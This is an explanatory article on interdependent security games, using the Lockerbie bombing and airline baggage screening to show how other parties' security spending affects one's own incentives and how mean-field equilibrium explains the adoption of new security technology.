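# Interdependent security games and the adoption of a new security technology as a mean-field equilibrium

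## Why one party's security depends on what others spend

In an interdependent security game, several parties each decide whether to pay for protection, and part of each one's risk comes from the others. The parties might be airlines that exchange baggage, owners of computers on a shared network, residents of an apartment building, or people who can catch a disease from one another. Any of them may pay for protection and still suffer a loss that began with someone who did not. Economists use the game to work out what the parties will choose when each looks after its own interest. A version for very large populations, in which each party responds to the average behaviour of the rest (a mean-field equilibrium), helps to explain why people adopt some new security technologies and not others.

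### Pan Am flight 103

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The bomb was in a radio cassette player inside a suitcase. Three judges of Scotland's High Court of Justiciary later tried two Libyans for the bombing. According to their 2001 opinion, *Her Majesty's Advocate v Abdelbaset Ali Mohmed Al Megrahi*, the suitcase left Malta unaccompanied on an Air Malta flight. Baggage handlers transferred it to a Pan Am feeder flight at Frankfurt and then to flight 103 at London Heathrow.

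Heal and Kunreuther, the economists who founded the theory, use airline baggage as their standard example. *Interdependent Security* (2004) describes a bag that entered the system under minimal security procedures in Malta and then passed through Frankfurt and London uninspected, because staff at each airport assumed someone had inspected it at the start.

The judges heard evidence against two parts of that account. Malta's airport had what they called "a relatively elaborate security system". Soldiers guarded the doors and tested every bag with an explosives sniffer, though it would not normally detect Semtex, a plastic explosive. Loaders then counted the bags into the hold and compared the total with the number checked in. Both figures were 55 for this flight. Nobody has established how the suitcase got aboard. The judges called this a major difficulty for the prosecution but still concluded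 that the suitcase's journey began in Malta. At Frankfurt, Pan Am did X-ray the bags that arrived from other airlines, but it had stopped checking that each one belonged to a passenger who had boarded.

A second trial may fill some of the gaps. Kunzelman (2026), in *US judge eyes January trial date for Libyan man charged in 1988*, reported that a federal judge in Washington aimed to begin jury selection on 19 January 2027 for the trial of Abu Agila Mohammad Mas'ud Kheir Al-Marimi, a former Libyan intelligence official whom prosecutors accuse of making the bomb. Newly discovered evidence, whose nature the court has not disclosed, had delayed the start.

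Why Pan Am stopped matching bags to passengers is better documented. The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990), an American inquiry for which the victims' families had campaigned, traced the decision to labour and delay. Under the written US rules for these airports, an unaccompanied bag could fly only if someone had opened and searched it. Sorting out the bags of connecting passengers was slow work, and a single missing passenger could hold up a departure. Pan Am bought X-ray machines, and by April 1988 it was using them in place of both matching and searching. If a connecting passenger failed to appear and the bag was already in the hold, headquarters told its security managers in Europe, "we go!!!!!" (Pan Am said that a US aviation official had approved the change orally. He denied it.)

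Airport X-ray machines could not reliably detect Semtex. The operator at Frankfurt had been trained for half a day by a colleague and a few hours by a supervisor, and had taught himself the rest. He listed thirteen parcels for the flight, but other records account for only twelve. Pan Am relied on its Frankfurt station's checks, so nobody at Heathrow checked the bags from Frankfurt again. That October, the airline's security chief for West Germany had reported being told to keep his staff to a minimum "for financial reasons".

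No one has shown that Air Malta was careless, and Pan Am had chosen to drop its own defence against transferred bags, so the simple story in which a careless airline undoes the work of a careful one does not fit the facts very well. The defence was not difficult to restore. Pan Am was matching every bag at Frankfurt again by 4 January 1989, two weeks after the bombing, once the US government had insisted on it.

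The case contains the decision problem that the theory addresses. However much Pan Am spent on screening the bags its own passengers checked in, the danger from bags that other airlines had accepted would remain. To remove that danger too, Pan Am had to use more staff and delay departures to repeat work that another carrier had in principle already done. Skipping this work brought a saving every day and risked a loss that might never occur, but Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, hold that this one bombing was enough to put Pan Am out of business.

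The parties also do not have to be close to one another. Heal and Kunreuther point to the power failure of August 2003, which began in Ohio and did its worst damage hundreds of miles away. An electricity company can maintain its own lines perfectly and still lose power because of a fault on another company's lines.

### The vocabulary of the theory

Suppose each owner in a block of flats is deciding whether to install sprinklers. Economists call each owner an *agent*, meaning any party that makes a choice, such as an airline or a software company.

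Suppose a fire has a one-in-a-hundred chance of starting in a flat this year and would do $50,000 of damage. The owner's *expected loss* is the damage multiplied by its probability, or $500. If she is *risk neutral*, she cares only about this average and would pay at most $500 to remove the risk for the year. Assuming risk neutrality mainly keeps the arithmetic simple. Many people are not risk neutral, and Kunreuther and Heal cite evidence that many fail to buy protection because they are short-sighted or short of cash, while others buy it for peace of mind. The assumption suits a large firm better than a household, but it fits poorly if a single disaster could bankrupt the firm.

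The fire may also start next door. The chance of a loss that begins in the owner's unprotected flat is her *direct risk*, and the chance of a loss that spreads from her neighbours is her *contamination risk*. If she goes without sprinklers, she raises her neighbours' contamination risk but doesn't have to compensate them. This is an *externality*, an effect of one party's choice on others that the chooser has no financial reason to take into account. Externalities can also be good. If she installed sprinklers, her neighbours would be safer and would owe her nothing.

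In economics, a *game* is any situation in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The sprinkler decision is a game because an owner's safety depends partly on whether the people upstairs have installed sprinklers. Her *best response* is the choice that leaves her best off given what her neighbours do. If they all have sprinklers, for instance, her best response may be to install them too.

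A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. A building with no sprinklers is in Nash equilibrium if no owner would gain from being the only one to have them. The same building, with the same owners and prices, might also be in equilibrium with sprinklers in every flat. All the owners may prefer the second equilibrium but remain stuck in the first, because none of them can reach the second without the others. The *status-quo equilibrium* is the one a population occupies before a new technology or policy arrives. In this example, it is the state of the building on the day a cheaper sprinkler goes on sale.

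Investments are *strategic complements* if a party gains more from investing when others invest, and *strategic substitutes* if it gains less. This distinction is central to Heal and Kunreuther's analysis, and they take it from the economists Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer.

Airlines' investments in baggage screening are complements because a bomb can destroy an aircraft only once. If a bag from another carrier would have brought the plane down anyway, keeping a bomb out of the airline's own check-in prevents no loss. The more danger the other carriers remove, the more often the airline's own screening determines whether the plane survives, and the more that screening is worth. If two bombs did twice the damage of one, other carriers' bags would still endanger the airline, but its own screening would be worth the same whatever they did.

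Vaccinations against influenza are substitutes. A fully effective vaccine protects its recipient from infection by anyone, so the risk from unvaccinated people doesn't make it less worth buying. But as more people get vaccinated, influenza becomes less common and the next person has less to gain.

### Where the theory came from

Howard Kunreuther of the University of Pennsylvania and Geoffrey Heal of Columbia University circulated a working paper in April 2002, seven months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress had by then required airlines to screen all checked bags for bombs. Kunreuther and Heal asked whether airlines would have had enough reason to do so without the requirement. They concluded that an airline has less incentive to screen bags if it expects other airlines not to.

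They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had examined the problem before, but they cited earlier work that contained several parts of it. Thomas Schelling had described *tipping*, in which some people change their choice and this makes the rest change theirs. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt had studied LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars, and found that it brought large benefits to people other than its buyers. Peter Orszag and Joseph Stiglitz had pointed out that homeowners ignore the safety that a less flammable house gives the neighbours. The narrower new element was that other people's failure to invest both leaves a party exposed and weakens that party's own reason to invest.

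The working paper extends the idea beyond airlines to cases where one party's protection affects others differently. Contamination is worse in a computer network, because a dangerous bag can destroy one plane, whereas a hacker who gets into one badly protected machine can often compromise all the others. The spread of fire falls between the two. The insurance agent for Heal's apartment building told him that a serious fire usually destroys the floor where it starts, damages two floors above with smoke and flames, and ruins two below with the water used to put it out. Residents farther away face little risk. Vaccination also benefits others, but each person has less reason to get vaccinated as more people do. A burglar alarm with a sign outside, by contrast, sends the thief to a house without one. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003), the version published in the *Journal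 of Risk and Uncertainty*, added protection against bankruptcy to these examples.

Terrorists and hackers, unlike fires, may well look for the weakest target. The original airline model, however, gives each unprotected airline a fixed chance of accepting a bomb, no matter how many others have invested. Heal and Kunreuther acknowledged in 2004 that this was unrealistic, and considered what happens when attackers turn towards airlines that have not invested. They tentatively suggested that this should give those airlines a further reason to invest.

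### Why a new technology raises a separate question

Much of this early work concerns underinvestment, or whether parties left to themselves spend less on security than would be best for all of them together. Researchers can study this question for any fixed set of products at fixed prices, but it is separate from whether people will adopt a new and better product.

Suppose a manufacturer introduces a baggage scanner that works better than the old ones and costs less. Every airline can afford it, and every airline would be better off if all of them had it. But the first airline to buy one would still receive unscreened bags from every other carrier, so it would benefit less than any later buyer. If that smaller benefit does not cover the price, it is sensible for the airline to decline. The others decline for the same reason, and the scanner goes unsold even though nothing is wrong with it.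 The launch therefore depends on the scanner's value to a sole owner, which may be much lower than its value once ownership is widespread.

Poor sales are therefore weak evidence of a poor product, though sometimes the product is at fault. After Lockerbie, the US Federal Aviation Administration announced that it would make American airlines buy 150 machines that used neutrons to detect plastic explosives, at an estimated cost of $175 million. Such an order overcomes the reluctance to adopt first, because every airline must comply. But the President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism found that in normal operation the machines could detect only amounts far larger than the most sophisticated bombs contained. The Lockerbie bomb probably weighed at most half the smallest amount the machines could reliably detect. The commission recommended postponing the programme until better technology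 was available.

Vaccines show that a population can start adopting a protective technology promptly and still end up with too little protection. A good new influenza vaccine finds its first takers with little difficulty, because the first person to have it is surrounded by people who might infect her and so has the most to gain. Uptake slows as the danger recedes, and it can stop while further vaccinations would still do more good than they cost. With scanners, the difficulty is in getting anyone to buy the first one.

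Kunreuther and Heal recognised this difficulty but did not resolve it. At the end of the working paper, they asked how investment in security gets started and whether it would be worthwhile to subsidise the first parties to invest so that others would follow. They thought answering these questions would take models in which parties decide one after another, whereas in their own models all parties decide at once.

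## The interdependent security game and its three classes

Kunreuther and Heal solved the game in which all parties decide at once. It builds on the choice an agent would face if it had no neighbours. Suppose its own unprotected systems have a probability p of causing a loss L this year, and it can remove this risk for a price c. Like the owner deciding about sprinklers, a risk-neutral agent invests if c is below its expected loss, pL. The price below which it gains by investing is its *threshold cost*. With p = 0.1 and L = 1,000, the threshold cost is 100.

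### An agent that can choose how much to spend

The decision is often how much protection to buy. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model of this choice in 2002. In their model, a firm faces a probability p of a breach, which it can lower to S(z) by spending z. If a breach would cost the firm L, it chooses z to minimize its expected loss plus its spending, S(z)L + z. It therefore spends until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

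Gordon and Loeb tried two families of formulas for S(z), and under both the best budget never exceeded 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss pL. One family is S(z) = p^(az+1), where a measures how productive the spending is. Under this formula, a firm should spend nothing on a system that is already very safe. It should also spend nothing on one that is almost certain to fail, because making it safe would cost too much.

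*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) gave a general condition for the bound. The breach probability must never rise with spending, and it must be *log-convex* in spending, meaning each further dollar cuts the remaining probability by no larger a percentage than the dollar before. The breach probability roughly follows this pattern if a firm buys independent safeguards, starting with the best value for money, and each stops a fixed fraction of the attacks that get past the others.

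The proof uses R, the expected loss that remains at the best budget z. At that budget, the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, so the loss is falling at a proportional rate of 1/R per dollar. Because the loss is log-convex, its proportional rate of decline was at least as high over every earlier dollar, so the loss before any spending was at least R·e^(z/R). The budget as a share of that original loss is therefore at most t·e^(−t), where t = z/R, and this is never larger than 1/e.

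The 37% bound does not hold under some other formulas. In *Dangerous Games*, a survey of research on cybersecurity investment, Fedele and Roner (2020) report Jan Willemson's result that the best budget can approach 100% of the expected loss if every dollar removes the same amount of risk until none is left. The bound also fails when protection is all-or-nothing, since an agent would be right to pay 95 to avoid an expected loss of 100. It therefore depends on a particular kind of diminishing returns and does not limit prices in the games below, where agents either buy protection or do not.

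### Two airlines

Kunreuther and Heal begin with two identical airlines. Each can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but not bags that arrive from the other airline. An airline that does not screen has a direct risk p that one of its own passengers' bags will destroy its plane, and it exposes the other airline to a contamination risk q. In their example p = 0.1, q = 0.2, L = 1,000 and c = 95. These probabilities are far higher than any real risk of a bomb, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The table gives one airline's expected cost.

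| | The other airline invests | The other airline does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **This airline invests** | c = 95 | c + qL = 295 |
| **This airline does not invest** | pL = 100 | pL + (1 − p)qL = 280 |

The last cell includes the factor (1 − p) because a bag from the other airline matters only if the airline's own bags have not already destroyed the plane.

If the other airline screens, screening removes an expected loss of pL = 100. If the other airline does not, screening reduces the expected loss from 280 to 200, a reduction of only pL(1 − q) = 80. The difference, pqL = 20, comes from the cases in which both airlines would have let a bomb through, so stopping one bomb would not have saved the plane.

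If c is below 80, each airline invests whatever the other does. If c is above 100, neither invests. If c is between 80 and 100, there is one equilibrium in which both invest and another in which neither does. A third, in which the airlines choose at random, matters little here. At a price of 95, each airline would pay 95 if both invested and expects to lose 280 if neither does. Yet an airline that invested alone would raise its expected cost from 280 to 295. At this price, an airline unsure of the other's intentions should invest only if it thinks the other is at least 75% likely to do so.

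Identical airlines cannot reach an equilibrium in which only one of them screens, because screening would have to cost less than 80 for the one that screens and more than 100 for the one that does not. Such an equilibrium becomes possible if their costs differ by at least 20.

### Where the prisoner's dilemma appears

At a price of 95, each airline wants to screen if it is confident that the other will, so a believable promise is enough to get both to screen. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, compare the airlines' situation with the coordination problems that economists had already studied, in which there are several equilibria and the parties have no obvious way to settle on the best one.

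The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when screening costs more. Suppose it costs 150. Both airlines would still gain by screening together, because each would pay 150 instead of expecting to lose 280. But if one airline screens, the other can save 50 by not screening, because its expected loss is then only 100. Neither airline screens, and neither can credibly promise to, because each would profit by breaking the promise.

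The same holds at any price between pL and pL + (1 − p)qL, or between 100 and 280 in the example. That range is nine times as wide as the range from 80 to 100, in which the airlines only need to coordinate. Kunreuther and Heal derived both ranges, and only in the narrower one can persuading a few members tip a whole industry. Unless there is some reason for the price to fall between 80 and 100, two airlines that would both gain from screening but do not screen are more likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma.

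### More than two agents

For more than two airlines, Kunreuther and Heal assume that a bag changes airline at most once and is equally likely to go to any of the others. Each of the n − 1 other airlines then passes on a loss with probability q/(n − 1). If none of them screens, the total contamination risk is 1 − [1 − q/(n − 1)]^(n−1). This equals q when there are two airlines and falls towards 1 − e^(−q) as the number grows. The threshold for an airline that screens alone therefore hardly changes, rising from 80 with two airlines to about 82 with ten or ten thousand.

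Identical airlines still all make the same choice in equilibrium. If only some screened, each of the others would face slightly less contamination than the airlines that did, and so would have even more reason to screen.

For computer networks, where one break-in can compromise every machine, Kunreuther and Heal assume that each unprotected computer endangers every other one with the full probability q. A sole investor's threshold is then pL(1 − q)^(n−1), which is about 13 with ten computers. With very many computers it is close to zero, so everyone investing and no one investing are both equilibria at almost any price below 100.

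This result depends on q staying the same as more computers join. In a large unprotected network, every machine is then practically certain to suffer a loss, even if its owner has paid for protection. That may describe a fast-spreading worm but is probably too pessimistic for most intrusions.

### The three classes

So far, protection has done nothing about contamination. Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2012), in *Interdependent Defense Games*, let it stop some contamination as well. Let Q be the contamination risk that an agent faces given what the others have chosen, so that Q falls as others invest and is zero when all of them have. Let k be the share of this risk that gets through the agent's protection. The agent expects to pay c + kQL if it invests and pL + (1 − p)QL if it does not. Its threshold cost is therefore

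pL + (1 − p − k)QL.

When others invest, Q falls. The sign of the bracket determines whether this raises or lowers the threshold.

The first of the three classes in Kunreuther and Heal's 2004 general model is *partial protection*, the case k = 1. An agent that invests removes its direct risk but remains fully exposed to risk from others. The bracket equals −p, so the threshold is pL(1 − Q), which rises as others invest. Investments are therefore strategic complements, and there may be more than one equilibrium.

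Their second class, *complete protection*, is the case k = 0. The bracket then equals 1 − p, which is positive, so the threshold falls as others invest and investments are strategic substitutes. Examples are a fully effective vaccine and baggage screening at El Al, the Israeli airline, which inspected the bags it received from other carriers as well as its own. The same industry can therefore fall into either class, depending on what its protection covers.

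Their third class, *positive spillovers*, concerns gains instead of losses. Suppose a company can pay for research that has a probability p of producing a discovery worth G, and a rival would learn of any discovery for free. If the rival does no research, the project is worth pG. If the rival does the same research, the company's own project matters only when the rival's fails, so it is worth p(1 − p)G. Investments are substitutes, as they are with vaccination, but here it is because a rival's research may provide the benefit for free rather than because a neighbour's vaccination removes a danger.

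The next table compares the classes for two agents, with the same p, q and L as before and G = 1,000. For the vaccine, p is the chance of catching the disease from the environment, as with cholera, and q is the chance of catching it from the other person.

| Class | Threshold cost if the other agent does not invest | Threshold cost if the other agent invests | Equilibria at prices in between |
|---|---|---|---|
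| Partial protection (baggage screening) | pL(1 − q) = 80 | pL = 100 | Both invest, or neither does |
| Complete protection (a perfect vaccine) | pL + (1 − p)qL = 280 | pL = 100 | Exactly one invests |
| Positive spillovers (research) | pG = 100 | p(1 − p)G = 90 | Exactly one invests |

Kunreuther and Heal write that complete protection and positive spillovers allow only one equilibrium. In these examples, however, the price determines only how many agents invest. If vaccination costs 150, one of the two people gets vaccinated, but it could be either, and each would prefer it to be the other. Tipping cannot occur, because one person's vaccination gives the other less reason to get vaccinated.

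When some agents are more exposed than others, there may be no stable set of choices. Chan and Ortiz, in *Computing Nash Equilibria in Generalized Interdependent Security Games*, consider agents arranged in a ring, each of whom can catch a loss only from the agent before. If protection is complete and the price is in the middle range, each agent wants to invest only if the one before has not. Investors and non-investors would then have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of agents, such as three. Agents who choose at random can still reach an equilibrium. Kunreuther and Heal's proof that a stable set of choices always exists assumes in its first step that investing is most attractive when everyone else invests, which is true of only one of the three classes, partial protection.

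### What the complementarity depends on

A population can get stuck without protection, and a few adopters could lead the rest to invest, only if investments are complements. Under partial protection, they are complements only because a second loss adds little or nothing to the first. *You Only Die Once* takes its title from this assumption. If losses added up, the threshold would stay at pL, and two airlines facing a price of 95 would both buy screening without needing to coordinate.

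Kunreuther and Heal also cover intermediate cases with a number d, which runs from 0, when losses add up fully, to 1, when a second loss does no further harm. For two airlines, the range of prices with two equilibria has width d·pqL, so it shrinks as losses become more additive. Kunreuther and Heal prove that no group of agents can tip the rest when d is 0.

The assumption suits a plane crash or a bankruptcy, but is less suitable for a company that suffers several data thefts in a year and has to pay to clean up after each one. It also matters in models with adjustable spending. *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities* (2010) describes computers in a cluster whose owners can raise their security level by degrees. The model multiplies the danger from the other machines by the chance that a computer's own weaknesses have not already caused a loss, which makes the investments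 complements.

Even if a second loss adds nothing, the range of prices with two equilibria is narrow when contamination is rare. It runs from pL(1 − Q) to pL, so its width is a fraction Q of pL, and Q is a fifth in the two-airline example. If the contamination risk were one in a hundred, the range would run only from 99 to 100, and the other airline's choice would matter only to an airline whose price was within 1% of its threshold. Estimates of security risks are rarely that precise. The range is wide only where contamination is common, as it may be when many machines can each infect the same one.

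Complementarity also disappears if protection stops even a modest share of the contamination. Chan and Ortiz show that the bracket in the formula is negative, making investments complements, only if k is greater than 1 − p. With p = 0.1, the protection must therefore let through more than 90% of the contamination. Suppose a new scanner also catches 30% of the dangerous bags that arrive from the other airline. An airline would then pay up to 140 for it if the other airline did not screen, but only 100 if it did, so the two airlines' investments are substitutes. The condition gets stricter as the direct risk gets smaller. With p = 0.001, complementarity disappears even if protection stops just 0.2% of the contamination.

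Much real protection probably fails this test. Chan and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect vaccines and computer security to reduce the risk from others as well as the direct risk. But *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) points out that in several published models, agents can reduce only the risk that starts with themselves. These models may make security investments seem to be complements more often than they are.

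Contamination that spreads in long chains is a partial answer to this objection. In one example by Lelarge, agents have ten neighbours on average. An infected neighbour infects an unprotected agent with probability 0.5 and a protected one with probability 0.1, so protection cuts the risk from each infected neighbour by four-fifths. But if nobody else has protection, nearly every neighbour becomes infected, and repeated exposure gives even a protected agent a 63% chance of infection. By Lelarge's formulas, protection lowers an agent's chance of a loss by about 36 percentage points when nobody else has it, about 45 points when half the population has it, and only 1 point when everyone else has it, because infection is then rare. Investments in this model are therefore complements when few agents have adopted and substitutes when nearly all have.

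Lelarge separates two effects of an agent's investment in security. It may make other agents safer, and it may also increase what they gain from investing themselves. The first effect alone can cause underinvestment, but tipping depends on the second. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), for example, uses only the first, which it draws from Kunreuther and Heal, to explain why the owners of AI agents in finance would spend too little on protecting them.

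Other models called "interdependent security" are games of substitutes. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) describes one in which two players benefit from each other's protection. If protection is worth half as much as its cost parameter, a player who expects no help would choose a protection level of one half, but in equilibrium each expects some help from the other and chooses one third. Fedele and Roner rewrite Kunreuther and Heal's game so that one firm's spending partly replaces another's. In the middle range of prices, one firm invests and the other does not in their version, whereas in the original both invest or neither does.

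### Other reasons to do what others do

Investments can be complements even if losses add up and nothing spreads from one agent to another. One reason is that attackers may turn to whoever has no protection. Kunreuther and Heal describe a burglar who picks one of n identical houses at random but avoids any with a visible alarm. With ten houses, the first owner to install an alarm avoids a one-in-ten chance of losing L, so the alarm is worth L/10. Once nine houses have alarms, the burglar is certain to choose the tenth, and an alarm there is worth L. At any price between these two values, the street may end up with either no alarms or alarms on every house.

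This range covers 90% of L, compared with 2% of L in the two-airline example. The example assumes that the burglar always robs someone if he can, whereas real thieves may give up or go further afield. But the mechanism does not need a high contamination risk or a special assumption about second losses. Until the last house has an alarm, alarms only shift the burglary to someone else.

An alarm has to be visible to divert thieves to other targets. Thieves cannot tell which cars carry the hidden LoJack device, so it may make them more cautious about all cars. Each new device therefore probably leaves the next buyer with a little less to gain. According to estimates that Kunreuther and Heal quote from Ayres and Levitt, buyers receive less than a tenth of the device's total benefit.

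When the attacker chooses targets, the chance of an attack depends on everyone's defences, so treating p as fixed is no longer justified. Chan and colleagues make the attacker a player who weighs the damage from each possible target against the cost of attacking it. The equilibrium then determines the probability of an attack, so it doesn't have to be estimated from past attacks, which are too rare to be a good guide. They let the attacker strike only one target at a time to keep the problem manageable.

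Shared standards can also make investments complements. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, could require its members to screen bags, and that members could refuse bags from airlines that did not. Similarly, member airlines already generally refused to honour a non-member's ticket. Suppose each airline that screens withholds business worth b from every airline that does not. An airline's threshold cost then rises by b each time another airline starts screening, whatever the risk from bombs.

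Customers who insist on protection have the same effect only if their number grows as adoption spreads. A customer who has always insisted on it raises the threshold by a fixed amount, which encourages investment but does not make one supplier's choice depend on another's. If companies that have bought protection then require it of their own suppliers, each purchase gives others a reason to follow. Protection becomes more like a fax machine, which is worth more to its owner when more people have one. Lelarge notes that in the ordinary case other people's security also helps those who have not invested, whereas other people's fax machines are useful only to those who own one.

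### Varian's three games

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian studies a related problem in which several people maintain a system that either works for all of them or fails for all of them. He distinguishes three ways their efforts may combine, using the walls of a city as an example. In the *total-effort* game, the city's safety depends on the strength of one wall, to which every builder adds. In the *weakest-link* game, it depends on the lowest point of the wall. In the *best-shot* game, there are several walls, and safety depends only on the highest one.

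In the total-effort game, only the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost exerts effort, and everyone else relies on that effort, unless there is a tie. In the best-shot game, too, only one person exerts effort. In the weakest-link game, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful member, so people match each other's effort. Any common level can be an equilibrium, from zero up to the most that the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost would choose.

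Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, give an example of each class from computing. The speed of a file transfer shared among many machines depends on their total effort. A company's network is often only as safe as its weakest password, because an intruder who gets past the perimeter can usually go further. Two points on the internet with several routes between them stay connected as long as the best-defended route survives. They also add a weakest-target game, in which the attack hits whoever has the least protection.

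In Kunreuther and Heal's game, by contrast, each agent faces its own loss, so one airline may lose a plane while the others do not. This makes it easier for adoption of a new technology to begin. In the weakest-link game, one person's effort achieves nothing if nobody else makes any, so nobody will go first unless the price falls to zero. An airline that screens alone still removes its direct risk, which is worth pL(1 − Q) to it. This value is positive as long as contamination is not certain, so an airline will screen before the others do if the price is low enough.

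## Mean-field equilibrium in a large population

Two airlines can each work out what the other is likely to do, but the owner of one computer among millions cannot do this for every other owner, even though her risk depends on them. The usual solution is to assume that she responds to the population average, which can make a game with a million players easier to solve than one with ten.

### Why agents cannot track one another

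If each of n agents either invests or does not, there are 2^n possible combinations of choices. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations, and 300 agents have more combinations than the observable universe has atoms. In *Interdependent Security with Strategic Agents and Cascades of Infection*, La (2015) names this growth as a main difficulty in analysing large networks. If all the agents are identical, only the number of investors matters, but real agents differ.

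The problem gets worse if security changes over time. In *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, Sachin Adlakha and Ramesh Johari give a numerical example in which a computer's security level can be any whole number from 0 to 50. Fifty such computers have more than 10^85 combinations of levels, and a complete strategy for one owner would specify an action for each. If she responds only to the average, her strategy needs 51 entries, one for each level her own computer might have.

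Even with unlimited computing power, the full solution would describe behaviour poorly. Adlakha and Johari doubt that people keep track of the exact actions of a very large number of others. Lelarge adds that, in security, agents could know one another's defences only if everyone disclosed them, which would also reveal them to attackers. Attackers would learn much less from a summary figure, such as the share of computers with up-to-date protection.

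The average is a reasonable substitute because the fluctuations of many independent agents largely cancel out. The term "mean field" comes from the practice in physics of replacing the many forces on a particle with their average. Economists and engineers have used the same idea under several names, including "anonymous sequential games" (Jovanovic and Rosenthal, 1988) and "mean field games" (Lasry and Lions, 2007).

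### The definition, in two steps

A *mean-field equilibrium* is a state of a very large population in which each agent makes its best response to the population average, and these responses together produce that same average. When agents choose only whether to invest, the average is the *adoption share* x, the fraction of the population that has invested.

To find an equilibrium, we assume a value of x and work out each agent's best response to it. Each agent can take x as given because no single agent is large enough to change it. We then calculate what share of the population would invest. If that share equals the assumed x, the state is an equilibrium and x is called a *fixed point*. Otherwise, agents who believed the assumption would act in a way that made it false.

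Consider a large population of identical agents with the same direct risk and loss as the two airlines, p = 0.1 and L = 1,000. Protection is partial, so it removes an agent's direct risk but not its contamination risk. That risk is now a function of the adoption share:

q(x) = 1 − 2^−(1−x).

An agent's chance of escaping contamination is therefore 2^−(1−x), which is one half if nobody has invested and 1 if everybody has. This formula is the large-population limit of the rule that Kunreuther and Heal used for many airlines. In both, a loss spreads only one step, from the agent where it begins to another agent.

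Under partial protection the threshold cost is pL(1 − q), which here equals

100 · 2^−(1−x).

It rises from 50 when nobody has invested to 100 when everybody has. Suppose the price c is 80.

| Adoption share x | Contamination risk q(x) | Threshold cost | Best response at a price of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50 | Do not invest |
| 25% | 41% | 59 | Do not invest |
| 50% | 29% | 71 | Do not invest |
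| 68% | 20% | 80 | Either |
| 75% | 16% | 84 | Invest |
| 100% | 0% | 100 | Invest |

If agents assume that nobody invests, protection is worth 50 to each of them, so nobody buys it at a price of 80 and the assumption proves correct. If they assume that everybody invests, protection is worth 100, so everybody buys it and the assumption again proves correct. If they assume that half invest, the assumption proves wrong, because protection is then worth 71 and nobody buys it.

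In the third equilibrium, about 68% of agents invest. Protection is then worth exactly 80, so every agent is indifferent between investing and not investing, and the split is consistent with self-interest. A small group of identical agents cannot split like this, because those without protection would face slightly less contamination than those with it. In a very large population, that difference disappears.

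### Reading stability from the curve

The equilibrium at 68% is unlikely to last because a small change in the share, in either direction, grows. If the share rose to 70%, protection would be worth 81 and everyone without it would want to buy it. If the share fell to 66%, protection would be worth 79 and everyone who had it would prefer to stop paying.

A graph of the threshold cost against the adoption share, with a horizontal line at the price, shows which equilibria are stable. Where the curve is above the line, investing pays and the share tends to rise. Where the curve is below the line, the share tends to fall. A crossing is therefore unstable if the curve is rising there and stable if it is falling. No adoption is stable if the curve starts below the line, and full adoption is stable if it ends above the line. At a price of 80, no adoption and full adoption are both stable.

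The unstable crossing is also the *critical mass*, the adoption share above which further adoption sustains itself. A population at 60% would fall towards zero, and one at 75% would go on to full adoption. This assumes that agents respond to the current share, but real agents may also act on what they expect to happen next.

An agent with complete protection, by contrast, avoids contamination as well as its direct risk, so its threshold cost is 100 + 900q(x), which falls from 550 to 100 as adoption spreads. At a price of 300, the threshold cost equals the price only at an adoption share of about 64%. This equilibrium is stable because protection becomes worth more than 300 as soon as some investors drop out. A large population can therefore settle at 64%, whereas three agents in a ring may have no stable set of choices.

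### Agents with different losses

Assuming identical agents is convenient but unrealistic, so Lelarge lets the loss L vary between agents, each of whom knows only its own. Each agent decides whether to invest based on the share of agents it expects to adopt, and in equilibrium that expectation is correct. He calls this a *fulfilled-expectations equilibrium*, a term from the economics of products such as fax machines. For a decision that agents make only once, it involves the same two steps as a mean-field equilibrium.

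Agents with the most to lose invest first. As adoption spreads, each new investor has less to lose than the one before, which lowers the amount it will pay. Under partial protection, it also faces less contamination, which raises that amount. A population has a critical mass only if the second effect outweighs the first when adoption is low.

That is not guaranteed, even under partial protection. If losses in the example were spread evenly between 0 and 2,000, the average would still be 1,000, but the most that the next agent to invest would pay would fall steadily, from 100 at the start to zero at full adoption. There would be one equilibrium at every price, and at a price of 80 about 39% of agents would invest. For the amount the next agent would pay to rise at all with adoption, an even spread around 1,000 would have to be narrower than about 470 to 1,530. Models with identical agents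 therefore exaggerate how often a population can get stuck, because when agents vary, some have enough at stake to invest without waiting for the others.

Lelarge also explains why a safer environment does not always encourage investment. When one more agent invests, protected and unprotected agents become safer, but not necessarily by the same amount. He calls the benefit to unprotected agents the *public externality* and the benefit to protected agents the *private externality*. The incentive to invest grows only if protected agents gain more than unprotected ones.

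In the example, moving from no adoption to full adoption lowers an unprotected agent's probability of a loss from 55% to 10%, or 45 percentage points, and a protected agent's from 50% to zero, or 50 points. Multiplying the 5-point difference by the loss of 1,000 gives the rise in the threshold cost from 50 to 100. Under complete protection, a protected agent is already safe and gains nothing from others' adoption, while an unprotected agent's probability of a loss still falls by 45 points. The threshold cost therefore falls by 450.

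The complementarity in the example is thus a small difference between two large benefits, because an agent gets most of the gain from other people's protection whether or not it invests.

### Security that has to be maintained

A single decision to invest describes buying a baggage scanner fairly well, but it describes computer security less well because software goes out of date and owners have to keep spending. Adlakha and Johari model this as a game without a fixed end, in which each player pays to raise a security level that may also rise or fall at random. Each player weighs today's spending against present and future losses, giving future losses less weight.

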